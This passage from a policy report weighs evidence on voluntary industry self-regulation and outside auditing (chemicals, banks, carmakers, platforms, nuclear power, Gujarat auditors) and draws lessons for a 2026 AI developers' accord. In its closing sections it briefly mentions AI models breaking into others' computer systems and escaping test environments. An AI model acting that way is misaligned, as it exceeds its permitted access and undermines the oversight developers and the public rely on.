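The same programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. The study counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

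The slides accompanying Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that 1.59% of members' plants had an accident in an average year, compared with 1.12% of other plants. The favourable result comes from estimating what would have happened to members' plants outside the programme.

The instrument this time was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal rules already required it to control. A firm with a high share could join at little extra cost because it had to cut much of that pollution anyway. The equipment for cutting emissions does little to prevent explosions or falls.

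The model implies that members' plants would have had accidents at a yearly rate of 4.31% without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. Members may have run more dangerous plants, but a fourfold difference is hard to accept on the evidence of one instrument. The result was statistically significant only at a weak threshold, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that threshold. Matching members' plants with outside plants that had similar recorded characteristics gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though this method can't correct for unrecorded differences.

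Still, both methods point to fewer accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a sensible reason why members improved safety but not pollution. An accident costs the firm money through liability and insurance, and better management can prevent some accidents without much new equipment. Workers also want a safe plant. Cutting toxic emissions often requires expensive changes to production, and the law didn't regulate some of those emissions, so a firm gained little by reducing them.

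The programme may also have made senior managers pay attention, because chief executives signed the yearly reports and faced pressure from their peers at regional meetings. The risk of embarrassment could be enough to prompt a cheap change that is already in the firm's interest, but probably not an expensive one that mainly benefits strangers.

### After outside certification became compulsory

The association's early attempts to check on its members were weak. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a 1992 survey in which the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 plants in the programme with nine questions about their policies. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by fellow members in 1996. When the campaign group repeated the survey two years later,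 only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information that the programme required.

By October 2002 the association was changing Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to the research by citing a new management system and outside verification of security. From 2005 members had to have independent auditors certify their management systems, and all had to complete the first round by the end of 2007.

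The requirement applied to every member from a known date, which gave economists an unusually good test. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

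*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft, used a different sample and had the same problem as the four-number example. In a simple comparison of pounds emitted, the gap between members and non-members shrank by a statistically significant 58,000 pounds per plant after certification. But members' emissions did not fall at a faster rate than non-members'. Members had started with higher emissions, so the same rate of decline meant a larger drop in pounds.

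Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, and also found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. In their 2014 draft, they found that membership as a whole, with or without certification, no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010. The early benefit may have faded, or non-members may have caught up.

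One likely reason for these disappointing results is that the auditors checked management systems, not emissions. A member had to show that it set environmental goals, assessed its progress and acted on what it found. It didn't have to keep its pollution below a set level, so a plant that polluted heavily could still pass if its paperwork was good.

According to the 2013 draft, laws and regulations also came to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. Non-members therefore had to do much of what members had promised, so certification could make less of a difference.

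Certification may still have helped. In the draft, certified plants' emissions began to look better than other plants' in 2009 and 2010, so the benefit may have been slow to appear. The draft also left out plants that moved between the two groups. If a careless firm gave up certification because it feared an audit, its plants would have been excluded, and the results would not have reflected one of the main benefits of checking.

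### Ski resorts and power companies

Two other programmes without penalties had similar results, though the evidence is weaker. American ski resorts launched Sustainable Slopes in 2000, with a list of environmental principles but no specific standards, outside checks or sanctions. *Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and de Leon, 2004) compared resorts in the western United States and found that participants tended to have lower environmental ratings than non-participants. A 2006 follow-up by Rivera, de Leon and Koerber found that participants did not perform better overall, a result that Vidovic and colleagues cite in their draft.

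Environmental groups rated the resorts, so the resorts weren't grading themselves. But the ratings reflected the groups' own priorities, such as whether a resort expanded onto undeveloped land. A resort could save a lot of energy and still get a poor rating because it had built a new run. The 2004 comparison also had no data from before the programme, so it could not show whether joining had changed anything.

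Climate Challenge was an agreement between American electric utilities and the Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) compared utilities that joined at the start with those that joined later, using the period from 1995 to 2000. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, had closer ties to the trade association and reduced their emissions more than late joiners, who got the same public credit.

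An average for all members would have hidden this difference. The difference also makes it unclear whether the agreement caused the early joiners' emissions cuts, because the political pressure that made them join could have made them cut emissions anyway. The same doubt applies to the higher scores of the first AI companies to sign the White House commitments.

In Responsible Care, by contrast, King and Lenox found that late joiners were much like the founders. Late joining is therefore a reason to look more closely at a member, but not proof of free riding.

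### ISO 14001

The most favourable evidence concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. A firm sets its own environmental goals, assigns staff and procedures to meet them, and reviews the results. To be certified, it must have an outside auditor check that the system is in place. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on emissions.

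Potoski and Prakash's theory of clubs explains why firms might pay for such a certificate. In 2005 they tested this theory on more than 3,000 American plants. After allowing for self-selection, they found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues call this one of the two most systematic studies of the standard. The other, by Toffel in 2006, used a different method and reached the same conclusion.

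Not all the findings are favourable. The same draft describes 2005 research by King and others, in which certification indicated that a plant was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Some of the earliest favourable studies were also poor tests. In two, the managers asked about the standard's benefits were probably the ones who had decided to adopt it. Another surveyed only certified firms, so it had no comparison group.

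Plants with the same certificate can also differ widely in practice. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared certified plants by how thoroughly they followed the standard day to day. Plants that followed it well had better environmental performance than plants that followed it poorly. The way firms choose and pay their auditors may partly explain why the latter were still certified.

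The results for ISO 14001 and Responsible Care are hard to reconcile at first. The chemical industry modelled its compulsory certification on ISO 14001, yet the same kind of audit was associated with lower emissions in one programme and made no detectable difference in the other.

The simplest answer is that firms choose whether to seek an ISO 14001 certificate, while after 2005 a chemical firm had to be certified to stay in its trade association. A firm that pays for an audit it could avoid may already care about its emissions or have customers who do. Statistical corrections can remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it. If so, the compulsory programme is better evidence of an audit's own effect, while the voluntary one shows the effect on firms that want to be audited.

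### Which features go with better results

The Tuck School of Business essay *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* uses King and Lenox's findings to list features that successful programmes tend to share. These programmes face an outside threat, either from campaigners or from possible regulation. They assess compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum to revise the rules. The essay also mentions a government report that credits the two researchers' work with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

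Later studies of certification suggest that last claim is optimistic. They support a narrower case for outside checks, in which what the auditor examines matters as much as having one. None of the Responsible Care studies tested a programme that required members to meet a stated emissions level, so they can't show how much better such a rule would work.

The firm's own interest seems at least as important. Responsible Care did best on accidents, which cost members money, and worst on emissions, which mostly harmed other people. Similarly, the utilities in Climate Challenge that faced the most political pressure did the most. These results match the prediction that firms keep promises that do little harm to their business, and they suggest that a threat of law can help even when the programme itself has no penalties.

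Researchers can disagree about whether a single programme worked, so these features are not a formula. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency ran the 33/50 Program, which asked firms to voluntarily reduce their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Some economists, including Innes and Sam, found that it worked, and others found that it didn't. Its effect is hard to measure partly because emissions were already falling, according to a draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Ignoring that trend makes the programme look more effective than it was.

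### How far the comparison carries to AI developers

The law required chemical plants to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, whether or not their owners had joined a programme. This gave these researchers a number that AI developers don't provide. The reports had errors, but they used the same units and began before Responsible Care did. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

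AI model safety has no standard unit like the pounds used to measure chemical emissions. Developers can report how often a model refuses dangerous requests in a test, but they may use different tests, and a model may behave differently once customers have it. Scores for published documents, such as Wang and colleagues', are more like the chemical firms' signed self-assessments than their emissions data.

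Incidents, such as a model entering someone else's computer system without permission, are easier to count. But Responsible Care's members may have looked dirtier because they reported more honestly, and this problem would be a much greater concern with AI incidents, since AI firms have more freedom to decide what counts as one.

There are also too few AI firms for a statistical comparison. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 yearly observations of plants, and serious accidents occurred in little more than 1% of them. At one observation per firm per year, the six signatories of the 2026 accord would need nearly 4,000 years to produce as many. Researchers could study individual models instead, but models from one developer share staff, methods and safeguards, so each new model adds less information than another independent plant would.

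A programme's effect is even harder to identify when a few firms dominate the industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in their working paper that this is because almost every firm in other concentrated industries tends to join at about the same time. The problem is extreme for the accord, which nearly every leading American developer signed on the same day. That leaves smaller firms, foreign firms and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft for comparison, and each differs from the signatories in ways that could affect safety.

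The chemical evidence is therefore more useful for predicting which promises AI firms will keep than for estimating how much an accord will improve their safety. A model deleting a customer's files is like an accident at a chemical plant, because the developer may lose the customer or face a lawsuit. A model making it slightly easier for a stranger to plan an attack is more like pollution, because the victims may never learn that the model played a part and the developer may face no penalty. If AI firms behave as chemical firms did, a voluntary standard will do more to prevent the first kind of harm than the second.

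## Case histories of regimes run by an industry's largest firms

Researchers can follow a voluntary programme from beginning to end even when nearly every large firm joins and few outsiders remain for comparison. The members of five programmes, in banking, cars, online platforms and nuclear power, dominated their markets, as the signatories of the 2026 accord do. Four programmes fell well short of their aims, and the fifth, in nuclear power, is the usual example of success.

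### Investment banks under voluntary supervision

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, offered to let large investment banks use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital their broker-dealers needed to absorb losses. In return, a bank had to let the SEC supervise its whole group. The SEC already supervised the broker-dealers, the units that trade securities and hold customers' accounts, but not the parent companies. Five banks with no other main regulator accepted: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

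The SEC wrote the rules, but ProPublica's *SEC oversight of investment banks was in shambles* describes the five banks as leading the campaign for the change. They joined for the lighter capital requirements, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), and because the European Union would otherwise have restricted their operations there.

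The five banks had more than $4 trillion in assets, and the Center for Public Integrity's *SEC allows investment banks to go unregulated* reports that the SEC assigned only seven people to oversee them. The inspector general gave a higher count of about 13 monitors and seven inspectors. A bank had to warn the SEC if its capital fell below 10% of its risk-weighted assets. The SEC could then ask the bank to fix the problem, but a bank that disliked the supervision could leave.

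In March 2008 Bear Stearns ran short of cash and agreed to a rescue by JPMorgan, with support from the Federal Reserve. The inspector general found that Bear Stearns had collapsed despite meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. SEC staff had known that it held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily and that its risk managers were short of staff and expertise, but they did not make it correct these problems. They also let the banks' internal auditors do critical checks that the rules assigned to outside auditors. The SEC admitted four of the five banks to the programme before it had finished inspecting them.

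Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme that September. By then, Lehman had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley were moving under the Federal Reserve's supervision. "Voluntary regulation does not work", Cox said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008). He argued that the programme had less authority because banks could withdraw whenever they liked.

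This explanation suited Cox because it blamed the programme's design rather than his staff. But the official inquiry into the crisis concluded that the SEC could have required more capital and stopped risky practices but did not, according to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*. In testimony published by the SEC, Cox himself said the programme had borrowed its capital measures from commercial banking, where they had similarly bad results. Commercial banks can't opt out of supervision, so the voluntary design can't explain the whole failure.

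There is a separate dispute over whether the programme helped cause the crisis. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, claimed in 2008 that the new rule had let broker-dealers borrow far more. The economist Andrew Lo, citing a speech by the SEC official Erik Sirri, replied that the rule had not changed the limits on their borrowing (The Baseline Scenario, *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, 2012). The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also found in 2009 that the banks had faced no explicit limit on total borrowing before or after the change.

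| Bank | 1998 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Three of the four banks had borrowed more heavily in 1998 than in 2006, so they didn't need the new rule to borrow that much. But all four banks' leverage ratios rose between 2004 and 2007. The figures leave out Bear Stearns and cover whole groups, whereas the rule changed capital requirements only for broker-dealers. American Banker's *SEC exemption that fanned crisis remains on the books*, an opinion piece, stresses that the programme usually lowered those requirements. SEC staff told the GAO that the banks had generally not used this freedom to take larger positions, but the staff were defending their own programme.

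The inspector general did not claim that the programme's faults caused Bear Stearns to collapse, and the SEC division that ran the programme called the report "fundamentally flawed". On this evidence, the rule probably raised borrowing less than its critics claimed, but the supervision that came with it did little to restrain borrowing.

### Carmakers and 140 grams

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, made a promise that anyone could check: by 2008, the average new car its members sold in the European Union would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The average had been 185 grams in 1995, according to Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*. ACEA settled the terms with the European Commission in an exchange of letters. Japanese and Korean carmakers soon promised to reach the same level by 2009.

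ACEA and the Commission monitored progress together, and the Commission published a report every year. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported that emissions had fallen by 11.8% by 2003, which put the average at about 163 grams. The carmakers had taken eight years to cut 22 grams and had five left to cut another 23. An unnamed Commission source told Just Auto that they would miss the target "by a little bit" and finish between 145 and 148 grams.

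That was optimistic. In 2006 the Commission warned of legislation if carmakers didn't try much harder, and the European and Japanese associations could give no firmer assurances than before, according to Transport & Environment's *Carmakers could face legislation*. In 2008 the average for all new cars sold in the EU, not only those of ACEA's members, was 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). If that figure is roughly right for ACEA's members too, they delivered 70% of the cut they had promised.

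Part of that cut came from selling more diesel cars, and DieselNet's *EU* describes the agreements as an important factor in that shift. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than similar petrol cars, but they typically emit more of the nitrogen oxides that pollute city air. The agreements covered only carbon dioxide, so carmakers could meet them in ways that increased nitrogen oxide emissions.

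The target was also an average for the whole association, so no single carmaker could break it. According to *So big cars can be more fuel-efficient too!*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, the industry refused to publish figures for each manufacturer. The group compiled its own and found that BMW cut its cars' average fuel consumption by 7.3% in 2007, while the market as a whole improved by only 1.7%. Without such figures, a carmaker that made a real effort would have got no more credit than one that left the work to others.

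The European Commission (2007) proposed binding limits, and the European Union (2009) adopted them in Regulation 443/2009, which gave each manufacturer its own target and a charge for exceeding it. The industry's voluntary promise may have helped it delay such a law for a decade. The EU's own goal of 120 grams by 2005 was stricter than that promise, and governments had postponed it three times, according to Transport & Environment (2007).

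The carmakers' promise had the advantage of setting a numerical target and a deadline. Nobody could seriously argue that they had kept it, and their failure became part of the case for a law.

### Platforms that report on themselves

Online platforms and advertising associations agreed to the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 at the European Commission's prompting, and a stronger version followed in 2022. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter all signed. The 2022 version has 44 commitments, such as giving researchers access to data, divided into 128 measures. Each large platform reports every six months on how it carries out the measures it has accepted.

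Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, checked the 859 pages of reports that the five companies published in early 2023. Two people independently graded each answer against the measure's requirements as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good), and the lead researchers settled disagreements. Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0. Even without Twitter, the companies left out at least some of the required description for 49% of the relevant measures and at least some of the required data for 58%.

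Some answers did not address the question. When asked how it helped users judge what they read, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Other answers were hard to believe. TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms. The platforms did worst on helping outside researchers, who are most likely to catch a false claim.

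Mündges and Park graded only the reports, not what the platforms did. The fact-checkers' association EFCSN (2024) accused some companies of misrepresenting their policies to appear compliant. Its members have a stake, because the code asks platforms to work with fact-checkers on financially sustainable terms. But GADMO's *CoP Monitor 2024 Published* (2024) reports that researchers who followed Meta and TikTok through the 2024 elections also found problems, including political appeals on platforms that officially ban political advertising.

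The signatories had also promised to develop indicators of whether the code was reducing disinformation. The indicators were due within nine months of signing, but the responsible working group had no workable proposal by then. Without them, even a perfect report on a platform's compliance could not show whether the code reduced disinformation.

Twitter left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. It had largely stopped taking part before then. Its last report had many empty sections and text that seemed to be copied from its website. After leaving, Twitter was still subject to the Digital Services Act, which places duties on any platform with more than 45 million users in the EU, and the European Commission opened proceedings against it under that law later that year.

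On 1 July 2025 the code became a formal code of conduct under that act, according to EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Joining is still voluntary, but a platform that breaks the code can now face penalties. As the change approached, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok "considerably scaled back their commitments", according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. American politics had also turned against policing speech online, so the prospect of penalties may not have been the only reason. Still, this timing would be expected if the companies had accepted some promises only because breaking them carried no penalty.

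### Banks that left together

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with support from the United Nations. Its members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak, it had nearly 150 members with over 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members voted on the alliance's rules and set their own targets, and a bank that broke its commitments risked, at most, losing its membership.

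Banks began to leave the UN-backed climate banking alliance after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024 (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Goldman Sachs left in December, and by early January the other five of the six largest American banks, including JPMorgan, had followed. Canadian banks left next, and the British banks HSBC and Barclays left in the summer.

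Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. In models of pre-emption, politicians threaten an industry for doing too little, but here they threatened banks for making a net-zero promise at all.

In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the rules, issuing guidance that gave banks more flexibility over climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, then left because the rules had become too weak, while other banks were leaving because they found them too strict. Triodos's chief economist, Stegeman, argued in *Triodos Chief Economist calls for robust regulation beyond voluntary standards* (2025)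 that banks retreat whenever voluntary climate promises "threaten to bite". On 3 October the last members voted to close the alliance.

A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025). In October the group said it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

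None of this shows whether the pledge ever changed the banks' lending, because a bank could leave and keep its targets, or stay and finance as much oil as before. A fair test would compare changes in members' loans to polluting industries with changes at similar banks that never joined, but there were few such banks to compare with the very largest members.

### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

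In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry then formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel that President Jimmy Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

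The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards that go beyond federal rules. According to an industry release on PR Newswire, *U.S. Nuclear Industry Will Learn Lessons From Fukushima, Industry Executive Testifies*, INPO had 350 employees in 2011, who evaluated every plant every two years, accredited training and circulated reports of operating problems.

According to the usual account, this works because a careless chief executive is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinions matter most to him. Inspectors, some on loan from other plants, watch the staff do their jobs. INPO then grades the plant and shows the grades to a private meeting of the operators' chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting its terms, but the public never sees them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every plant and can shut one down,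 serves as a backstop to INPO.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. No American plant has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members to measure how much of the improvement INPO caused.

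Critics doubt that the regulator was as strict as this account requires. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reviewed 14 special inspections that the NRC began in 2010 after troubling events, and concluded that many of the events happened because owners, and often the NRC, had tolerated known problems. Both are campaign groups, but their evidence makes it harder to treat the nuclear industry as a model of strict enforcement.

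### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | Cost of a breach | Outside threat | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banks, 2004–08 | The SEC, at the banks' urging | SEC staff and the banks' own auditors | A request to put things right | EU restrictions on unsupervised groups | The SEC closed it during the crisis |
| Carmakers, 1998–2008 | Their association, in talks with the Commission | The Commission and the association | None for any single firm | EU legislation | Missed target, then a binding law |
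| Disinformation code, from 2018 | The signatories, at the Commission's prompting | The platforms themselves | None at first | The Digital Services Act | Became part of that act's system in 2025 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021–25 | The members, by vote | Mostly the banks themselves | Loss of membership at most | Antitrust claims against members | Members left, then closed it |
| INPO, from 1979 | INPO | INPO's inspectors | A poor grade before peers, and worse insurance terms | Closure by the NRC; public rejection of nuclear power | Still operating |

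We can't estimate how often such regimes succeed from the one success among these five, because these are famous cases. Spectacular failures lead to inquiries that leave good records, while a dull programme that works may never be studied. INPO is included because people cite it as a success. The table can suggest explanations, but the five cases differ in at least five ways, so it can't show which difference mattered.

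After inspecting how people work, INPO gives each operator its own grade and penalizes a bad one, and this most clearly sets it apart from the other regimes. The carmakers' association had one average for all its members, and the platforms graded themselves. Access alone doesn't explain the difference, since SEC staff met the investment banks regularly and saw many of the dangers at Bear Stearns. They failed to act for lack of will, according to the crisis inquiry, or for lack of authority, according to Cox.

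INPO's members also have little to gain by leaving. An operator that left would still need its NRC licence and would probably face harder questions from the regulator and the insurer. Twitter likewise remained subject to the Digital Services Act. But the American banks reduced their political risk by leaving the climate alliance.

The effect of an exit depends on who leaves. If the largest members leave, the rest are at a disadvantage and may weaken the rules to keep others from following. Even the threat of an exit can weaken enforcement. The five investment banks stayed in the SEC's programme until the crisis, but a supervisor who knows that a bank can leave has a reason not to press it too hard.

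The 2026 accord is more vulnerable to departures than the banking alliance was. It has six signatories, while the alliance had nearly 150, so losing one would matter far more, and its terms set no penalty for leaving. Musk, who withdrew Twitter from the disinformation code, signed the accord for xAI.

### Competition and a shared fate

A common explanation for INPO's success is that its members barely competed and that all of them stood to lose from one operator's accident. In 1979 most were utilities with regional monopolies and state-approved prices, so they could tell one another about their mistakes without losing customers and could often recover the cost of safety through their prices. The accident at Three Mile Island had put the whole industry's future in doubt.

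A shared fate is not enough to make firms keep standards that carry no penalty. Within about six months of Bear Stearns' collapse, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and the other two large investment banks had sought the Federal Reserve's protection. Yet the banks had competed for the same business throughout the boom, and none had the means or the right to inspect another's mortgage holdings. Chemical firms also shared a damaged reputation after Bhopal, but their programme did not cut emissions by a worthwhile amount.

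The effect of competition is harder to test. From the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets, and many reactor owners began to sell power at market prices. INPO kept operating, which suggests that such a body can survive some competition. But by then it had two decades of experience and the backing of a regulator and an insurer. Founding such a body among close rivals would be harder. Competition in electricity is also milder than in AI, since skipping an inspection doesn't give a reactor's owner a better product to sell.

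AI developers only partly meet the condition of a shared fate, since a failure too small to alarm the public might send one developer's customers to a rival. They don't meet the condition of weak competition at all, as the closely spaced releases of September 2026 showed. An agreement to delay releases together could draw the same antitrust complaint that the banks faced.

Part of INPO's method might still work for AI. Developers could share reports on how a model got out of a test environment, for example, without revealing much about how they built it. Peer inspection would be harder to adopt. A nuclear operator can let an engineer from another plant watch its control room, but OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers read its training code. Its inspectors would have to come from outside the industry, and they would need a reason to report findings the firm didn't like.

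## Experiments and field evidence on auditors

Under the third layer of the White House accord, each signatory picks its own outside auditor. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the accord sets no standards for the auditor's qualifications or independence. A firm may therefore pay its auditor and replace it after an unwelcome report.

In most auditing, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Their experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

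### The usual arrangement in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with a high potential to pollute. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules are strict on paper. An audit firm can serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can remove it from the list of approved auditors for a false report.

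Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Plants could also shop around for a favourable report, which gave auditors good reason to become known for leniency.

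### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half at random for a new arrangement that lasted two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the rest as they were. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
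3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual arrangement, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. The table gives results for airborne dust, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of that limit.

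| Arrangement | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Plants that clean up only as much as the law requires could produce an honest cluster of readings just below the limit, but the colleges' repeat readings showed no such cluster. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported 7% of plants above the dust limit, compared with 59% in the colleges' readings.

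Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

### Where pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new arrangement. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on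 the cap.

The dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced those limits probably explains why the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, it did so in over 70%. A truthful report was therefore likely to bring such action against the worst polluters but not against the others, which carried on much as before.

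The experiment can't show which of the four parts worked, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business, even with repeat checks. Higher pay without checks might raise auditors' income without changing what they report.

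When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at the plants in the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This hints that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the rise. The two years were also too short to show whether auditors and the colleges that checked them would eventually collude.

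### Factory auditors and firms that police themselves

Evidence from other markets supports part of the Gujarat result. Many global brands send auditors to check their suppliers' factories against codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had visited the factory before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

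*Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier account of the research, attributes such differences to how strict the auditors were. That is plausible, but nobody repeated the measurements as the colleges did in Gujarat. A returning team might record fewer violations because it has grown friendly with the managers, or because the factory fixed the faults from the last visit. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also be better run. The finding on payment deserves more confidence than the others because an experiment in another industry supports it.

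Two studies of American plants examined what happens when firms promise to find and report their own violations. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that plants that made this promise had fewer abnormal events resulting in toxic pollution afterwards, but only if they had clean records. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that plants with poor records were less likely to follow through, and concluded that self-regulation can't replace deterrent enforcement.

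The 2010 study also gives some reason to think a standard can work without penalties. Ruvinsky reports in *Virtue or Else* that surveillance by regulators did more than threats to make firms keep such promises, and that Short thought activists could provide "another set of eyeballs". If watching alone is enough, an evaluator inside an AI firm could improve the firm's conduct without any power to punish it. However, the regulators who watched these plants could also fine them, and the plants' managers probably had that in mind.

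### Who examines the AI developers

On 12 September 2026, before the accord existed, Dario Amodei proposed that AI firms take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. He committed Anthropic to the proposal, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

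Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The firms feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

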